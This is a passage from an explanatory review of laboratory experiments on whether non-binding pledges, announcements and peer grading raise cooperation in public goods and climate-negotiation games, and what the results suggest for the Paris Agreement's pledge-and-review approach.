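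In some groups, the researchers told two of the three members whether the third had kept an earlier promise, and in others they said nothing. They counted only what those two members took, so that the third member's own honesty or greed could not directly affect the result.

| Third member's record | Tokens taken by each of the others, record hidden | Tokens taken by each of the others, record known |
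|---|---|---|
| Kept the earlier promise | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Broke the earlier promise | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Knowing that the third member had kept a promise led the others to take 2.4 fewer tokens (p = 0.047). The difference was about two tokens even in the first round, before anyone had seen how the third member would play this game. When the record was hidden, an honest third member did not significantly change what the others took over the five rounds (p = 0.174).

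Whether people had kept their promise helped predict how much they took. Those who had kept it took 12.7 tokens per round, compared with 16.1 for those who had broken it. Both groups took more than they had pledged, but by the last two rounds promise-breakers exceeded their pledges by about 4 tokens and promise-keepers by about 2.

Learning that the third member had broken a promise did not significantly increase what the others took (p = 0.72). Perhaps they already expected little from a stranger. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 26 groups knew they had a promise-breaker, compared with 109 that knew they had a promise-keeper.

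In the published version, Goeschl and Soldà conclude that only trustworthy pledgers can use pledges to raise cooperation. Their evidence that a good record helps is stronger than their evidence that it does so through pledges. Every group made pledges, so information about a member's record might have raised cooperation without them. Goeschl and Soldà also report that the other group members responded less strongly to a high pledge (a plan to take a lot) when it came from a known promise-keeper. But their calculation has no separate term for the record, so the same pattern would appear if the other members took less in general because they trusted that person, even if they ignored the pledge.

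## Do pledges help in games modelled on climate agreements?

Governments also make pledges that nothing enforces. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and announces it as its "nationally determined contribution". Experts review its progress, other governments discuss it, and all the parties periodically assess whether they are on course to keep warming well below 2°C. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had tried to press governments into agreed cuts from above. The Paris approach, known as "pledge and review", relies on announcements and on what others think of them, which gave economists a new reason to study non-binding pledges.

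Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) point out in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* that nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. In a laboratory, researchers can compare groups that play with pledges or reviews to groups that play without them.

### Announcements and a fixed target

Voluntary national targets date from the Copenhagen conference of 2009. A few months later, Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, tested whether announcing contributions helps a group reach a fixed goal. They put 240 students in Magdeburg into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account". If the account reached €120, all six kept the money they had left. If it fell short, a draw gave each of them a 50% chance of losing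 it all.

The experimenters fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal version, everybody paid €2 a round. In the unequal version, three members paid €4 a round and started round four with €28, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40. The richer players were meant to resemble industrialised countries that grew wealthy while they polluted.

In half of the groups, members also announced their planned payments, first after round three for the remaining seven rounds and again after round seven for the last three. The screen showed whether the plans added up to €120.

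| Groups that reached the target | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Unequal groups had trouble because each obvious way of sharing the remaining €84 left either the rich or the poor players with nothing to gain. If all six paid €2 a round, the poor would end with €14, the same as they could expect on average from paying nothing more and risking the draw. If the rich instead made up the difference from the first three rounds, everyone would end with €20, which the rich could also expect on average from paying nothing. The groups that succeeded chose the second solution, with rich and poor players each paying €20 on average. In the groups that tried and failed, the poor paid €21 and the rich €16. Four unequal groups finished within €4 of the target.

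Announcements let members notice such a gap while they could still close it. They also seem to have kept some groups from giving up. Eight of the 20 groups without announcements had nearly stopped paying by round seven, compared with four of the 20 with them. In the unequal version, groups announced an average of €71 for the last seven rounds and paid €72.

*Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes the gain from communication as dramatic, which is a strong word for so few groups. If announcements had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the one among the unequal groups, 2 successes against 6, about one time in six. With the equal and unequal groups pooled, it would produce a gap at least as wide as 7 successes in 20 against 13 in 20 about one time in nine.

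Carlsson, Ek and Lange add support for this effect in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*. They found that non-binding pledges improved a group's chances of reaching the threshold in games where players could be unsure where it lay. Pledges helped most when the lowest contribution, rather than the total, decided the result.

### What grading did to goals, pledges and contributions

The Magdeburg players could see who had broken their pledges but couldn't comment on it. Barrett and Dannenberg added the review. Their 195 students, in groups of five, each had 5 black chips worth €0.10 and 15 red chips worth €1. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the five members. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20 for certain. Each chip above 50 reduced the probability of this loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100 chips. A group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't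 reduce the risk without giving up some of the more expensive red ones.

Each member first proposed a goal for the group, and the median proposal became the goal. All five then pledged, and after that they contributed in two stages. In some versions the members also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

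Grading had its strongest effect on proposals for the group's goal, which cost players nothing to make. The average proposal was 79 chips without grading and 92 when grading came after the pledges or at the end. It was 85 when grading came in the middle, but that increase was not statistically significant. Pledges also rose in all three graded versions, with weaker statistical support. They rose because the goal did, since each extra chip in the goal went with about a fifth of a chip more in each member's pledge, which is an equal share in a group of five.

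Grading after the pledges or between the stages did not raise contributions significantly (p > 0.30 for both). Grading at the end raised them by 19%, from about 58 to 69 chips, which is on the edge of significance (p = 0.112), and cut the average probability of disaster from 84% to 62%. That reduction in risk would be worth about €4.40 to each member, so the effect would matter if it is real, but the estimate rests on ten groups in each version. Because the grades came after the last decision, they could have affected contributions only if people cared in advance about the grade they would get.

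Members' pledges were only loosely related to their contributions. For each extra chip they pledged, members contributed about a third of a chip more. They contributed about three quarters of a chip more for each extra chip they expected the others to contribute on average, as conditional cooperators would. Nearly everyone who pledged little gave little, but only some of those who pledged a lot gave a lot.

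A high pledge earned a better grade only when the grading came straight after the pledges, with nothing else to judge. Grades in the middle of the game depended only on the first contribution. At the end, members who had pledged more got worse grades than those who had contributed the same amount after smaller pledges. Throughout the game, members graded themselves more generously than others graded them. In the final grading, they gave themselves 2.4 on average and received 3.6 (lower is better).

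Every group in this experiment set a goal and made pledges, so the experiment measures what reviewing adds to pledging but can't show whether the pledges themselves helped.

### Pledges that need the other side's approval

In the economist Bård Harstad's theory of pledge and review, each party pledges its own contribution, and any party that finds the set of pledges unacceptable can veto it. They must then all start again, which takes time. He concludes that this process raises contributions only when the parties are uncertain how patient the others are. Lippert and Tremewan ran a two-person version in Auckland with 310 participants, who met a new partner in each of 20 rounds.

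Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. If either player voted against the pledges, each received a refusal payment, which represented the cost of delay in Harstad's theory. This payment was always 12 in one version. In the other two, it was 6 or 18 with equal probability for each player, and players learned both players' amounts either before or after pledging.

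Selfish players should pledge everything if they learn only afterwards what refusing the deal would pay them. A player who would get 6 by refusing badly wants the deal, but a partner who would get 18 will refuse any deal that pays less. If both have pledged 12, the deal pays each of them exactly 18, so a full pledge insures a player against getting only 6. When refusing always pays 12, players don't need this insurance, and selfish players should pledge at most 2.

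| Refusal payment | Predicted pledge (of 12) | Average pledge | Votes ending in agreement (%) | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges or vote | – | – | – | 2.6 |
| Always 12 | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 70 | 5.5 |
| 6 or 18, known before pledging | 2 to 5.5 | 5.7 | 53 | 3.5 |
| 6 or 18, learned after pledging | 12 | 6.2 | 46 | 3.3 |

The results were nearly the opposite of what theory predicted. Contributions were highest where it predicted almost none, and they stayed high for all 20 rounds, while contributions in the ordinary game fell. Players in all three voting versions earned about 10% more than players in the ordinary game.

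Lippert and Tremewan think the vote let conditional cooperators test a partner without risk. Suppose one player pledges 12 and the other 6. If both accept, they earn 13.5 and 19.5 respectively, and if either refuses, each earns 12. The player who pledged 12 can therefore give up 1.5 to reduce the other's earnings by 7.5, which makes a low pledge risky. Given how people voted, pledging nothing was the least profitable choice and pledging 8 the most profitable.

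Uncertainty may have weakened the mechanism because players who could hope for kindness from their partners had less reason to pledge everything. Players with a refusal payment of 18 often accepted a deal that paid them less, to spare a partner who would otherwise get 6. They cast 19% of their votes this way when they learned the amounts after pledging, and 9% when they knew them beforehand.

From these results, Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the Paris procedure may be useful even without uncertainty. Their experiment resembles Paris more closely in the negotiation than in what follows. Once both players had voted yes, the computer collected the money, so nobody could break a pledge. A government that dislikes another country's pledge can refuse to ratify, but nobody can force the countries that do ratify to make their promised emission cuts. The vote is more like the contract that needed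 every signature than like the announcements in Magdeburg.

### When members can protect themselves

Countries can also spend money on sea walls and air conditioning, which help only the countries that pay for them. McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2022), in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, tested whether pledges work better when people have that choice. Theirs is also one of the few climate experiments to compare groups with and without pledges in a game with no threshold.

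The 192 students in Innsbruck played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, each student had 10 tokens and faced a possible loss of 20. Each token spent on group protection lowered the probability of a loss by 2.5 percentage points for all four members, which reduced each member's expected loss by half a token. This is an ordinary public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. In half of the groups, players could also buy private protection, and each token spent on it reduced the size of their own loss by 1.5 tokens if the loss occurred.

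Private protection is worth buying only if the loss is more than two thirds likely, which happens when the group has put in no more than 13 of its 40 tokens. Believable pledges could therefore encourage people who want to match the others' contributions. They could also persuade people that they don't need private protection, which frees their money for the group.

| First round, average tokens | No pledges | Pledges |
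|---|---|---|
| Group protection, no private option | 6.69 | 7.42 |
| Group protection, private option available | 5.44 | 7.31 |
| Private protection, where available | 2.77 | 1.40 |

Pledges raised group spending by 1.87 tokens when players could also protect themselves (p < 0.01) and by 0.73 tokens when they couldn't (p = 0.179). McEvoy and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that pledges work better when people can protect themselves. But a significant gain in one setting and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the gains differ, and the difference between them is only about 1.3 standard errors.

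The tests also treat the four members of a group as independent, although they saw one another's pledges before deciding. In the worst case, the larger gain is about 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.8.

Over all ten rounds, neither gain was significant. Pledges started at about 8 tokens and gradually fell, and contributions fell faster. In the first round, three quarters or more of the players gave at least what they had pledged, but members came to expect shortfalls, and those who expected larger ones pledged less themselves. McEvoy and colleagues are right that players treated pledges as informative. When members guessed how much the others would give, they put about equal weight on the pledges they had just seen and on what the others had given in the previous round.

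### When nobody knows what a promise will cost

Governments promise emissions cuts for ten or fifteen years ahead without knowing what these will cost. Koch and Lange studied this uncertainty in an online pledge experiment with 780 students in Hamburg, who played in groups of four. Before five rounds of a public goods game, each player made one pledge to contribute up to 20 units per round. Each unit contributed paid every group member half a point. Contributing a unit cost some players 0.6 points and others 1.8, so they lost 0.1 or 1.3 points on each unit after receiving their own half point.

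In some groups all four members had the same cost, while in others two had the low cost and two had the high cost. Some groups learned the costs before pledging and others afterwards. In half of the groups, members graded one another's pledges and later contributions, using the same school grades as in Magdeburg.

Uncertainty about their own costs made players cautious. Without grading, players who knew their cost was low pledged about 15 units, and those who knew it was high pledged 11 or 12. Players who did not know their cost pledged about 12, as if they expected it to be high.

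| Average units per member | Pledge, no grading | Pledge, grading | Contribution, no grading | Contribution, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known, same for all | 12.9 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Costs known, mixed | 13.4 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Costs unknown, same for all | 12.4 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Costs unknown, mixed | 12.2 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

When players pledged without knowing their costs, grading raised contributions significantly only in groups whose members all turned out to have the same cost. Koch and Lange consider mixed groups the realistic case and conclude that there is reason to be sceptical of peer review.

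Contributions were higher with grading in all four rows, and the difference was statistically significant in mixed groups that had known their costs from the start (p = 0.026). The gain in the last row is small, but there were only 15 groups of each kind, too few to rule out a gain as large as the one in the row above. In the second row, grading raised contributions by almost 3 units while pledges fell slightly, so a review can increase contributions without increasing pledges.

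The grades also explain who bore the cost. In *Non-compliance and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Koch and Lange (2021) had preregistered the expectation that members would be lenient towards people with high costs who fell short of their pledges. Instead, members of the mixed groups graded by the number of units they received, regardless of the giver's costs. Where costs were mixed and known in advance, most of the gain from grading came from the high-cost members, who nearly doubled their contributions and ended up with about 41 points a round, against 52 for the others. Poorer countries might reasonably object to a review that worked like this.

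### Why a threshold changes the result

Groups in most of these games promised more than they delivered, and reviewing the pledges often raised them more reliably than it raised contributions. Announcements alone helped most clearly in the game with a fixed target of €120. As the restaurant and hunting examples suggested, announcements can help people coordinate when each of them wants to do their part.

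If a player in the Magdeburg game has €22 left in the last round and the account is €2 short, paying the €2 leaves the player with €20 for certain. Keeping it leaves an even chance of €22 or nothing, worth €11 on average. A selfish player who believes that the others will do what they announced therefore pays. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a red chip costs €1 and returns at most 45 cents to the person who gives it, even after the group has passed 50 chips. In the Innsbruck game, a token returned half a token. All three games include the threat of disaster, but a single player's payment can be the one that prevents it only in the Magdeburg game.

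The real climate looks more like the second game. Scientists can't say exactly how much carbon dioxide would trigger dangerous change, and each country's cuts reduce the danger by a small amount. Carlsson and colleagues' result suggests that pledges may still help when nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* compares certain and uncertain thresholds with 240 participants, but all of them made pledges, so the experiment can't show whether pledges help.

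Early contributions differed more between successful and failed groups than pledges did. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the 11 successful groups, which contributed at least 75 chips, had pledged 91 on average, and the six failed groups, which contributed 50 or fewer, had pledged 75. In the first contribution stage, members of the successful groups contributed 12.6 chips each, and members of the failed groups 5.8. The Magdeburg groups that reached €120 also paid more than the others in the first round in which they had a choice (€1.90 per player against €1.20). These differences don't prove that early contributions cause success, since generous groups would both start high and finish high, but they suggest that a group learns more from first contributions than from pledges.

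One or two free riders were usually enough to make a group fail, partly because the others contributed less after seeing them free ride. Better communication may not change free riders' behaviour. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages helped cooperative players persevere when their group had fallen behind, but did not sway genuine free riders.

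### From student groups to governments

Experiments with students can test whether a rule changes behaviour when everything else stays the same. If grading one another has little effect on five people who see every contribution and measure it in the same chips, there is reason to doubt that review will be enough for governments. This isn't proof, because governments face pressures that students in a laboratory don't, such as newspapers reporting missed targets and voters who may care about them.

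Several other differences make cooperation harder for states. As Barrett and Dannenberg note, countries stated their Paris pledges in different terms. Some promised to limit total emissions, some to limit emissions relative to economic output, and others to stay below what they would otherwise have emitted. This makes it hard to tell whether two similar countries are promising similar efforts. Nearly 200 countries take part, and the temptation to free ride generally grows with the size of the group. When some countries burn less coal and oil, fuel prices fall and others burn more, whereas the students' contributions did not make it cheaper for others to do harm.

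The people who make national promises are often not the ones who have to keep them. In Vanberg's die-rolling experiment, people kept their own promises but gave no special weight to a promise that somebody else had made to the same partner. A minister who inherits a predecessor's pledge is in a similar position. The comparison is loose, since states have laws and reputations that outlast any minister, but it is a reason not to assume that people's dislike of breaking their own word carries over to governments.

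McEvoy and colleagues think their results are most relevant to groups of intermediate size, such as a community deciding whether to build dikes or manage a forest to reduce wildfire risk. In such a community, individuals bear the cost themselves and can choose between protecting the community and protecting their own homes.

These experiments also don't test one of the main arguments for the Paris design. Harstad's theory implies that countries which choose their own pledges will promise less than they would under a negotiated treaty, but that more of them will take part. The students all had to take part. Schmidt and Ockenfels let people stay out, and individual pledges attracted hardly any more participants than an enforceable common minimum did.
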